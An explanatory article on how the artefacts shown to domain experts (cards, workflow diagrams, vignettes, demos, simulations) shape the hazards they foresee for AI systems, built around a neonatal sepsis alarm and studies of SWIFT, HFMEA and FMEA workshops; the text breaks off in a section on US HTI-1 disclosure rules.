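# Which artefacts best help domain experts anticipate how an AI system could go wrong

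## What are experts asked to foresee, and what are they shown?

Risk elicitation is a planned exercise in which an organisation asks people what could go wrong with a system, usually before anyone depends on it. When the system uses AI, the organisers often ask domain experts, such as nurses, pharmacists, air traffic controllers and caseworkers, who know the work the system will be used in. These experts can rarely watch the finished system in use, so the organisers show them an artefact instead, such as a document, a diagram, a story or a working demo. Engineers have searched military and space systems for possible failures since the 1940s, and hospitals adapted their methods in the early 2000s. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether the choice of artefact changes what the experts find.

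### An alarm for sepsis in premature infants

A Dutch hospital has developed an algorithm that estimates whether a very premature baby is about to get late-onset sepsis. This infection begins after the first week of life, comes from bacteria in the baby's surroundings, and can cause brain damage, organ failure or death. Doctors find it hard to diagnose because the early signs resemble those of other conditions in newborns and laboratory tests tend to turn positive late. Many doctors therefore start antibiotics on suspicion alone, although the drugs carry risks for these babies.

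Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used the algorithm as one of three case studies for a formal method of hazard analysis. In their account, the alarm goes to a physician, who makes the final decision and may order a blood culture, diagnose sepsis, prescribe antibiotics or decide that the baby is well. The baby has most at stake, but the alarm also affects the parents, the nurses, the laboratory that runs the tests, the hospital's management and the team that built the algorithm. At the time of their analysis, the algorithm was running in "shadow mode", producing predictions that nobody on the ward acted on. They therefore had to reason about a clinical use that did not yet exist, much as domain experts in a risk elicitation usually have to reason about a use that hasn't begun.

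In *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) developed their model from the records of infants born at 32 weeks or earlier and admitted between 2008 and 2019. They compared minute-by-minute readings of heart rate and blood oxygen from 292 infants who had late-onset sepsis and 1,497 who did not. At the moment when doctors first suspected an infection, the model reached an AUC of 0.73, which is the chance that a randomly chosen infant with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen infant without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The team then replayed whole hospital stays hour by hour. The model flagged at least 47% of the infants with sepsis before any doctor had suspected it, while staying within three alarms a day, which the developers took as the limit beyond which staff would suffer alarm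 fatigue and stop responding.

### From error to harm

Suppose the model gives an infected baby a low score. This is a model error, because the output does not match the facts. A failure mode is a specific way in which a step, a component or a person's action can go wrong. In this case, no alarm sounds when one should. A hazard is a state of the system or the work that can lead to harm, such as an infected baby going untreated while the physician believes the risk is low. The harm is the injury the baby then suffers.

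A hazard can last for hours without causing harm. Under the system safety definition that Rismani and colleagues use, it leads to a loss only "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". For example, an experienced nurse may notice that the baby looks grey and call the physician, which ends the hazard before the baby is harmed.

The physician can also catch an error earlier, before it affects treatment. If the model raises a false alarm and the physician examines the baby and finds nothing, the error takes up a few minutes. But if the physician prescribes antibiotics to be safe, the same false alarm leads to treatment the baby did not need.

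Harm can also occur without any model error. A physician may misread a correct alarm, or discount it because the last two were false. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could produce acceptable results in such a case, because the loss arises when a clinician misunderstands an imperfect alarm or trusts it too much.

The published figures contain a less obvious example. If the model flags 47% of infected infants early, about half will have set off no alarm by the time a doctor becomes suspicious. The model is performing as its developers reported, but a physician who takes the lack of an alarm as a sign of health may wait longer than they would have without the model. To find this hazard, somebody has to think about how doctors interpret the absence of an alarm.

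Safety writers do not all use these terms in the same way. Rismani and colleagues use "loss" instead of "harm", and they include lost time, reputation, privacy and quality of care along with death and injury. Their hazards for the clinical use of the alarm include a physician diagnosing sepsis too late. By the definitions above, the late diagnosis is a failure mode and the untreated baby is the hazard. This difference matters little within a single analysis, but it causes problems when someone compares the lengths of two hazard lists.

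### Why neither side sees the whole path

The developers chose the data, defined what counts as sepsis and set the threshold for the alarm. Some hazards are visible only to someone who knows about these choices. Van den Berg and colleagues, for instance, deliberately left out variables that would reveal that a doctor already suspected an infection. A model trained on such variables could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but it would be useless for warning the doctor sooner. A clinician who saw only the finished alarm could not notice this problem. Yet identifying these variables takes clinical knowledge, and Rismani and colleagues list a data team's failure to consult physicians among the possible causes of loss.

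The developers can replay old records to find out which alarms would have sounded, but the records can't show how physicians and other staff would have responded, so somebody has to assume it.

Clinicians know what happens once a tool is in use. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse paged at two in the morning, for the third time that shift, because an algorithm has flagged possible sepsis in a patient who has no fever and seems well. The clinicians who respond to such tools did not build them, and few have seen their validation data. Most of the article's reasons why sound tools fail in practice are ones that ward staff would recognise at once: the alert comes too late to help, sits deep in the electronic record, interrupts at a bad moment, or moves work from physicians to nurses without anyone acknowledging it.

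But a nurse who knows the ward may still not know how often the algorithm is wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted an earlier commercial tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, a validation at one large academic centre found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. A clinician who knew those two figures would worry about different things from one who had heard only that the hospital was getting an early-warning system. Experts therefore need some information from the developers before they can apply their own knowledge, and they get it through an artefact.

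Several sets of rules require this kind of search. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, manufacturers must identify hazards in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. In England, the NHS has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it, and both require a hazard log. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and another deadline to August 2028, but left the risk management duties unchanged. The later date applies to AI inside regulated products, which would probably include a sepsis alarm sold as a medical device. The European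 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), who thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment merely bought time. None of these rules specifies what clinicians should be shown when they look for hazards.

### Five families of artefact

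The artefacts organisers use fall roughly into five types. The table shows what each type would give a neonatal physician or nurse who had to think about the sepsis alarm.

| Family | What it shows of the sepsis alarm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cards: standard documents on a model (model card) or on a whole AI system with its safeguards and tests (system card) | The infants in the training data, the accuracy figures and the intended use | What else is happening on the ward when the alarm sounds |
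| Task analyses and workflow diagrams: breakdowns of the work into goals, or drawings of its steps in order | The route from alarm to blood culture to antibiotics, and who takes each step | How often the alarm is wrong, and anything beyond the edge of the drawing |
| Scenario vignettes: short accounts of a particular person who uses the system or feels its effects | One physician with one baby on one night, under pressures that a reader can imagine | Every situation that did not occur to the writer |
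| Demos: working versions that experts can try | The wording of the alarm, and how it responds to cases that the expert feeds in | Tiredness, interruptions and the results of acting on the alarm |
| Simulations: staged work with the system in it | Physicians and nurses dealing with the alarm among their other tasks | Rare events, and habits that form over months |

A simulation, as the term is used here, includes people. The developers' hour-by-hour replay had none, so it belongs with the accuracy figures that a card might include. The families are also combined in practice. For example, a vignette can accompany a diagram, or a demo can accompany a card.

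### Why the form matters as well as the content

The right-hand column gives one reason why an artefact affects what experts find: they will have trouble questioning a part of the system that they know nothing about. Layout is a second reason, because two artefacts can contain the same information and still lead people to think of different things. *Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?* (Colligan, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) tested this idea with the staff of an anticoagulation clinic. The paper took the idea from research on external representations, meaning information that exists outside anyone's head, for example as marks on paper or in the shape and position of objects.

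Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, use arithmetic as an everyday example of how the form of a problem affects its difficulty. Most people can multiply 73 by 27 with a pencil, but would find it harder to multiply LXXIII by XXVII, although the numbers are the same. Zhang and Norman's experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves three objects of different sizes between three places. The solver may (1) move only one object at a time, (2) take only the largest object from a place, and (3) put an object only where it will be the largest. In one version, people had to memorise all three rules. In another, the objects were stacked cups of coffee and people memorised only the first rule. The stacking made it impossible to break the second rule, and breaking the third would have spilled the coffee. The coffee version was much easier,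 although both had the same logical structure.

When the experimenters asked people afterwards to describe the rules they had followed without being told, few could. An expert reading a workflow diagram may well do something similar, and unintentionally look for problems only in the steps it shows.

Position on the page seems to matter in itself. In another experiment, with 36 undergraduates, Zhang and Norman represented the order of the three objects by location, size or colour. People were faster and made fewer errors with location than with size or colour. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving*, found that disguised versions of tic-tac-toe led players to adopt different strategies, although the games had the same structure.

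Findings from students solving puzzles may not carry over to a neonatal ward, but there is some evidence from medicine. *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions to stop clinical* (Elting, Martin and colleagues, 1999) reports a study of 34 physicians who were running trials at a cancer centre. They saw the results of hypothetical trials as tables, pie charts, bar graphs or icons, and were asked whether they would stop the trial. The format significantly affected the accuracy of their decisions. Colligan and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians and nurses reasoned differently about a diagnosis when a new display grouped the patient's data by bodily function, instead of presenting it in the traditional chart.

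All these tasks are narrower than a search for hazards. The puzzle and the trial decision each have a correct answer, but nobody has a full list of the ways a sepsis alarm might hurt a baby. The form of the artefact therefore probably matters more in a search for hazards. Colligan and colleagues note that the format of a representation can determine which parts of a problem people explore, especially when the task is new to them or involves discovery. Looking for hazards in an unfamiliar system meets both conditions.

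In the sepsis case study, Rismani and colleagues drew the clinical use of the alarm with the physician, the laboratory, the patient and the warning system, but left out the nurse and the parents to keep the drawing simple. An expert asked to mark the weak points on it could easily mark a blood test that the physician orders too late, but would have nowhere to mark a nurse who silences the third alarm of the night, or a mother who sees that her baby has changed colour and cannot get anyone to listen.

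## How can we tell whether an artefact surfaced the right hazards?

A list of hazards can leave out something that could hurt a baby on the ward, or include something that could never happen there. Coverage is the share of relevant hazards that an exercise finds, and realism is the degree to which a named hazard could occur in the actual setting. If a group of nurses and physicians names 40 hazards of the sepsis alarm, nobody can calculate their coverage, because there is no full list to compare theirs with. Realism is a little easier to judge, because a reviewer can consider the hazards one at a time, but the judgement is still partly a guess.

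Researchers judge a list of hazards by indirect measures, and a poor list can do well on any of them. They count the hazards, ask experts how plausible or new they are, check whether a second group finds the same ones, look at how widely they range across kinds of harm, or compare them with recorded incidents.

### Two workshops at an anticoagulation clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) applied most of these measures to one pair of lists. They worked with a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients come in for a blood test every six to eight weeks, and the pharmacist uses decision support software to help set the next dose.

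Ten members of staff took part in two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None had used a method of this kind before. Both groups worked from the same hierarchical task analysis, which breaks the clinic's work into goals and sub-goals, from obtaining the list of patients to concluding the appointment. The same facilitators ran both workshops in the same room on the same day. One group finished in 2 hours using the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), in which the facilitators ask what would happen if a step went wrong. The other took 6 hours, including lunch, using Healthcare Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), in which the group lists the ways each step could fail and scores them.

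The SWIFT group identified 61 hazards and the HFMEA group 72. The difference means little, because the count depends on how finely a group divides its hazards. For example, the SWIFT group listed the possibility that a patient might be unaware of an invitation as one hazard, while the HFMEA group listed it twice, for two kinds of invitation.

All ten participants said their workshop had identified realistic hazards, and nine said it had identified the most serious ones. But neither group had seen the other's list, so these ratings could not account for hazards their own group had missed.

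The paper contradicts itself on whether the workshops identified new hazards. According to the text, only HFMEA participants thought theirs had, but the table of answers shows that all five SWIFT participants agreed that theirs had. The answers to another question fit the text better. Four of the five HFMEA participants said the workshop had changed their understanding of the risks, compared with one of the five SWIFT participants. Even clear answers would reveal little about how completely a workshop covered the hazards, since a hazard that is new to one pharmacist may be familiar to the manager. Participants may also count a hazard as new when nobody had thought of it before because it could not happen.

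The main test was whether two methods produced similar lists of hazards. Potts and colleagues reasoned that the lists should be similar if both methods found the significant hazards, so a large difference would show that at least one method had failed. Two researchers compared the lists independently, and at first they agreed only moderately about what counted as a match (kappa = 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches, such as when one group had listed staff being unaware of a patient's transport needs and the other had listed a failure to identify special requirements of any kind.

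Of the 61 SWIFT hazards, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Of the 72 HFMEA hazards, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. Even counting partial matches, each group found fewer than half of the other's hazards.

The groups agreed most on the blood test, where each listed five hazards and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed five hazards and the HFMEA group listed 13, with no full matches. Agreement was no better on the hazards that mattered most. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording an incorrect dose, had no match at all. Another of the 12, failing to understand the limitations of the software's algorithm, had a partial match.

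Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with what the service already knew from incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board discussions. This earlier work had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely left it out. The choice and checking of the blood-testing machines and the suitability of the rooms were also largely missing. Neither group mentioned hygiene, safe needle handling, or a mismatch between the electronic record and the paper record the patient carries.

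The task analysis probably explains many of these gaps. It covered only work under the service's direct control, so it left out messages that went astray between the clinic and a family doctor. A faulty machine had no obvious place in it either, because it is not a step in anyone's work. The HFMEA group discussed how well patients understood their treatment, which the earlier work had treated as a central safety issue, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Only a narrower item, making sure that the patient understands a new dose, reached the list. No group worked from a different diagram, so we cannot tell from the study how much a wider one would have helped. Neither group included a family doctor or a patient, who might have raised the missing problems even with the same diagram.

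### Estimating the hazards that nobody named

The overlap between two groups' lists can give an estimate of how many hazards both groups missed. The method, capture-recapture, became popular among ecologists for counting animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have adapted the method to inspections of requirements and designs. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts, Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as one catch and estimated how many remained undetected.

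At the clinic, the HFMEA list can serve as the first catch and the SWIFT list as the second. Let *n*₁ be the 72 HFMEA hazards, *n*₂ the 61 SWIFT hazards, *m* the number on both lists and *N* the unknown total. If the SWIFT list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the HFMEA group should have found about the same share of that list as of the total:

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

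Potts and colleagues used Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count to reduce the bias in small samples:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

They counted a partial match as half a match. Starting from the SWIFT list, *m* is 17 + 11/2 = 22.5. Starting from the HFMEA list, it is 16 + 14/2 = 23, because one hazard on one list sometimes matched two on the other. With the midpoint, 22.75, the sum is:

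*N* = (73 × 62) / 23.75 − 1 = 4,526 / 23.75 − 1 ≈ 190

Together the two groups named about 110 different hazards (72 + 61 − 22.75), which leaves about 80 that neither group named. On this estimate, the HFMEA group named 38% of all hazards, the SWIFT group named 32%, and the two combined named 58%.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a match. The table repeats the calculation with the two other obvious rules.

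| Treatment of partial matches | Hazards on both lists (*m*) | Estimated total (*N*) | Named by neither group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 16.5 | 258 | 141 |
| Count each as half | 22.75 | 190 | 79 |
| Count each as a full match | 29 | 150 | 46 |

The formula also rests on assumptions that a hazard workshop is unlikely to meet. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four: the population does not change between the catches, no marks are lost or misread, the two catches are independent, and every member has the same chance of being caught. Deciding whether two differently worded hazards are the same is equivalent to reading the marks, and the table shows how much can go wrong in that step.

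Two lists are independent if a hazard's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. If the lists tend to contain the same items, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains for patient registers. If they tend to contain different items, the estimate is too high. The two groups at the clinic had the same diagram, facilitators and mix of jobs, all of which would push them towards the same hazards. Both groups will also tend to name the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which again makes the overlap too large. The estimate of 190 is therefore probably too low. The article on patient registers recommends at least three lists, because nobody can measure the dependence between two lists without another source.

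Unrealistic hazards have the opposite effect. They lengthen one list but rarely match anything on the other, so they raise the formula's estimate of how many hazards remain to be found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives the simplest case. If one list is complete and correct, and only half the items on the other are genuine, the basic formula gives twice the true total. At the clinic, suppose that a tenth of each list consisted of events that could not happen, and that none of these had matched. Without them, the lists would have 65 and 55 items, and the estimate would drop from 190 to about 155. Every estimate of coverage that uses this method therefore depends on a judgement about which hazards are realistic.

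The estimate excludes hazards outside the shared diagram. If both groups overlook the family doctors, the overlap between their lists will not reflect the omission. The figure of 190 covers only the hazards that these people, looking at this diagram, had some chance of naming. This is a serious weakness for comparing artefacts, because a narrow diagram can make coverage look better. If a narrower task analysis had led the groups to write lists as long as before but with 45 hazards in common, the estimated total would be about 97, and the two lists together would seem to contain nine-tenths of the hazards.

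Developers who can run an AI system many times have another way to estimate what they have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Good-Turing estimator, which ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. Its classic form divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 12 kinds of failure had each turned up exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 1.2%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. They tried the method on records of AI coding agents at work.

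Their method needs a supply of outputs from realistic tasks, a way of recognising a failure, and a rule for deciding whether the failure is new. A workshop provides none of these. The experts name each hazard once, and their list does not record how often it would occur. But a test of outputs can miss hazards that experts might see, because the outputs may contain nothing that a tester would label a failure. For example, a physician may be falsely reassured when the sepsis alarm stays silent.

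### Different people using the same method

At the clinic, both the method and the people changed, so either could have caused the disagreement. In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) gave two groups the same method, FMEA, the industrial technique from which HFMEA derives. Fourteen staff from two hospitals in one NHS trust formed two groups of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, pharmacist and nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. They analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong.

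The two groups each mapped the process, and their maps were similar. One had 8 main steps and the other 10, and both ran from prescribing through administration to monitoring. The differences seemed to reflect who was in each group. The group with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the group with four pharmacists included two pharmacist reviews.

Each group then listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl divides 17 by the combined total of 100 and reports an overlap of 17%, but that total counts every shared failure twice. Each group found 34% of the other's list, which is almost the same as the 32% and 37% at the anticoagulation clinic, where the groups had used different methods. This suggests that a change of people alone could have produced most of the disagreement at the clinic, although the two studies matched their hazards by different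 rules, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 144 failures for the antibiotics, about 60 of which neither group listed.

The groups differed even more over which failures mattered. In FMEA, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. For a drug going to the wrong patient, one group's number was 12 and the other's was 168. Over all 17 shared failures, the totals were 1,165 and 4,518. The groups' lists of the five most urgent failures did not overlap. One group put problems with prescribing and monitoring at the top, such as a doctor never receiving the test results, while the other was most worried about nurses giving the drug at the wrong time or rate. If the hospital had acted on every failure with a number of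 at least 168, it would have had to address 3 failures according to one group and 34 according to the other.

One problem with failure mode and effects analysis is that it multiplies scores that are only rankings, as *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, probability and detection give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity raises the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010) found that the procedure a team uses to settle its scores can also change the order of the failures.

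Lists of hazards can differ for good reason. FMEA is used to find steps that can fail, while STPA, a method based on systems theory, treats an accident as a problem of control. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, the two address distinct aspects of risk and can identify different causes, so an organisation that used both would want the lists to differ. But when two similar groups use the same method on the same process, as in Shebl's study, the most plausible explanation for low agreement is that each group found only some of the hazards.

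### Comparing the list with recorded incidents

One check is to compare the listed hazards with incidents that have already happened, since those are certainly realistic. Shebl and colleagues compared the failures that the two antibiotic groups had listed with reports about the same drugs in the trust's incident database. They found 22 relevant incidents from January 2006 to January 2009, and 13 of these (59%) matched a type of failure the groups had listed. Of the nine that the groups had missed, seven involved doses that a patient never received and two involved a prescription for the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body).

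These misses include omitted doses, the most common kind of report, but both groups had listed the drug being out of stock and the patient having no cannula, either of which could easily lead to a missed dose. One group had also listed the wrong route of administration, but as a mistake in giving the drug rather than prescribing it. An assessor who followed the chain from cause to effect might have given the groups more credit. Some of the disagreement over what counts as finding a hazard comes from where in that chain assessors look for a match.

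The groups met in 2009, after the incidents, and some members may have known about them, so the 59% figure might overstate their foresight. Experts looking at a new AI system would not have that advantage. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result in radiotherapy. A centre's FMEA for lung cancer treatment had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, so it had anticipated about two-thirds.

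Matching is a poor test, however, of whether the remaining items on a list are realistic. A hazard that matches no report may still be common, because most hospital incidents never reach a database. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems detected about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and a study in which spontaneous reports identified only 1% of prescribing errors. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 211 operations in which trained safety observers in the operating theatre recorded 65 departures from expected care per 100 cases, compared with 7 on handwritten cards and 1 in the electronic system.

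A predicted hazard may also be absent from incident reports because the exercise led people to prevent it. If nurses warn that the third alarm of the night will go unanswered, and the hospital changes the alarm, the incident never occurs and the warning looks mistaken.

The antibiotic study shows that it is hard to check experts' scores against incident reports. The FMEA teams expected most of the failures they identified to recur at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also scored severity much higher. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have exaggerated or imagined the worst outcome of each failure. But so few incidents reached the database that we can't tell from the reports how often the failures really happened.

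Some reports also deserve more weight than others. A radiotherapy clinic described in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* collected 304 reports in about 15 months and used them to update its hazard analysis. Of these, 6 were adverse events, 32 were near misses, and the other 266 were inconveniences. If researchers scored an artefact by the share of such reports that experts had foreseen, the score would mostly measure how well the experts predicted inconveniences.

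A new AI system has no incidents of its own, so researchers turn to public collections about other systems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers report for their models with 967 risks from 43 published frameworks and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors compile from media reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares each AI incident with the company filing in force on the day it happened. The same precaution makes sense for hazard lists, because it stops warnings added after an incident from counting as foresight.

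Public collections of AI incidents also have gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor define an incident slightly differently. The OECD's monitor can also split one event into several entries when news articles appear months apart, and harms from AI are under-reported. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of incident evidence. Newspapers are likely to report a wrongful arrest, but they probably won't report that a physician waited an hour too long because no alarm had sounded. These collections are therefore least useful for the quiet failures in ordinary work that domain experts are best placed to describe.

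### Measuring the spread over kinds of harm

Some studies of AI avoid the need for an incident record by sorting the harms that people name into categories and measuring how evenly they spread. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all the named harms that fall into category *i*, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If every harm on the list concerns privacy, *H* is 0. If half concern privacy and half concern delayed treatment, *H* is 1, and an even spread over four categories gives 2. The score is easier to picture as 2 to the power of *H*, which is the number of categories that would give the same score if the harms were spread evenly over them.

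*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the measure with 17 types of harm to test whether stories widened people's thinking. The 45 participants came from a university, and most had a technical background. Those who had read no stories scored 2.329, which is equivalent to an even spread over about 5 types of harm. Those who had read stories scored 2.927 (about 8 types), and those who had also discussed them with simulated experts scored 3.701 (about 13 types).

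The highest possible entropy score with 17 types of harm is log₂ 17, or about 4.09. Someone who knew nothing about the system could reach it by naming each type equally often, and would score higher than all three groups. Entropy therefore measures how varied the harms are, not how realistic. Zhao and colleagues did have judges rate how likely the harms and benefits in the stories were, but those ratings don't cover the harms that participants went on to name.

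A low entropy score can be appropriate. If the main danger of the sepsis alarm is late treatment, a ward team might list 12 different ways that could happen. All 12 would fall into one category, so the list would score 0, but it would be more useful to a hospital than a list with one vague item for each of 17 types of harm. Nobody knows what a complete and realistic list would score, so a rise in the score is an improvement only if the extra variety consists of hazards that could occur.

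The score also depends on who does the sorting. In the storytelling study, two coders assigned each harm to a type and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44. Because the score describes a group's pooled answers, it can be high even if each member thought of just one kind of harm. A high score may be good enough for an organisation that collects everyone's answers, but it does not show that any one person came to see a wider range of harms.

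### The missing comparison

The most direct way to find out which artefact works best would be to give the same domain experts several artefacts for the same AI system and compare the hazards they name. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), in which each participant did the same task with a one-page card and with a longer report with similar content. But the study measured how well the two formats communicated the risks and benefits of hypothetical AI systems, such as a licence plate detector, to people mostly in non-technical roles. It did not ask experts to look for hazards in their own work.

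Older research on hazard analysis provides little of the missing evidence. Heideveld‐Chevalking and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of methods for finding risks around surgery. Only five reported anything about the quality of the method, such as whether two observers would agree, and none of those five studied HFMEA.

A direct comparison would be hard to run well. A nurse who has thought of a hazard while reading a system card will still have it in mind when she looks at a workflow diagram, so whichever artefact came second would seem to add less. Researchers could vary the order, or give each artefact to different people, as Potts and colleagues did with their two methods. With different people, they would need several groups for each artefact. The antibiotic groups in Shebl's study used the same method on the same process, yet each missed two-thirds of the other's list, so a difference of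 that size between a card group and a diagram group could be due entirely to who was in each group. The researchers would also need a rule for matching hazards, fixed in advance, and reviewers from the ward to judge how realistic each hazard is without knowing which artefact prompted it.

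## What can experts foresee from a system card?

Developers often use system cards to report facts that staff cannot observe themselves, such as how often a model misses an infection. To find a hazard, a nurse then has to work out what those facts would mean on a night shift.

### What the documents contain

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the card's usual sections: the model's training and testing, version and licence, intended and unsuitable uses, ethical considerations, and risks and limitations. Developers write most model cards, and other developers are the main readers, although some researchers have built interactive versions for a wider audience.

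Meta's system card is an interactive web page for people who use its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories use the same name for the much longer documents they publish with a new general-purpose model, some of which exceed a hundred pages. Much of their content reports the results of safety tests, such as how often the model invents facts or helps a user who asks for something dangerous. A physician could learn from one that the model sometimes invents facts, but the laboratory did not test it on her ward's discharge letters, so she would have to work out for herself what an invented allergy or dose in a letter could lead to.

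*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca et al., 2024) presents a card for describing one particular use of a system. The card includes a small diagram of how people interact with the system, and fields for the purpose, context, users, other people affected, inputs and outputs, and foreseeable misuse. Another field records whether the system is a safety component, meaning that its failure would endanger people or property. Hupont and colleagues compared the card with seven other formats, including model cards and Meta's system cards, and found that none recorded this. They designed the card to help readers decide which of the EU AI Act's risk levels applies, which takes less detail than a search for hazards. The 11 experts who validated the card had to know the Act reasonably well, but did not have to know any workplace where such a system would run.

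Impact assessment reports are longer and describe a system's expected effects on people and society. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, divides the report into five sections: the system's use and the teams behind it, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance. The risks section sorts risks into failures of the technology, problems in how people interact with it, and wider effects on society, and gives each risk a likelihood and a level.

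### From an entry to a hazard

The table shows part of an imaginary card for the Dutch sepsis alarm. The first three entries come from the published study of the model, and the others are made up.

| Entry on the card | What a nurse or physician could foresee from it |
|---|---|
| Intended population: infants born at 32 weeks or earlier | Staff rely on the alarm for a baby born at 35 weeks, although nobody has tested it on such babies |
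| Inputs: heart rate and blood oxygen, minute by minute | A sensor slips while a parent is holding the baby, and the model scores the bad readings |
| Training data: admissions from 2008 to 2019 | The ward has changed its monitors since then, and the alarm has become less accurate |
| Unsuitable use: deciding when to stop antibiotics | A tired physician uses a low score for exactly that |
| Maintenance: the developers update the model once a year | The alarm starts to behave differently, and nobody has told the night staff why |
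| Developer and source of funding | Very little |

Readers foresee each hazard by combining an entry in the card with something they already know about the ward, such as that sensors slip. A data scientist who doesn't know this could read the entry on inputs and see no problem. The entries on population, inputs and unsuitable uses probably help most, because they describe the conditions the developers had in mind, and clinicians know when a ward departs from them.

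### Blank cards, and a rule against them

Many real cards lack these entries. Rao and colleagues examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in July 2024. About 60% of the models, 461,181 in all, had cards. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of a section on another card. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards. An earlier analysis they cite found such sections for 39 of the 100 most downloaded models, and those sections dealt mainly with technical limitations. A company that sells software to hospitals probably documents its products better than the average contributor to a public website, but these figures show how little developers tend to write about risk when nobody requires it.

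The federal government did require such disclosure for much of the software in US hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact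 Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses. Clinicians could therefore have found most of the entries in the table above.

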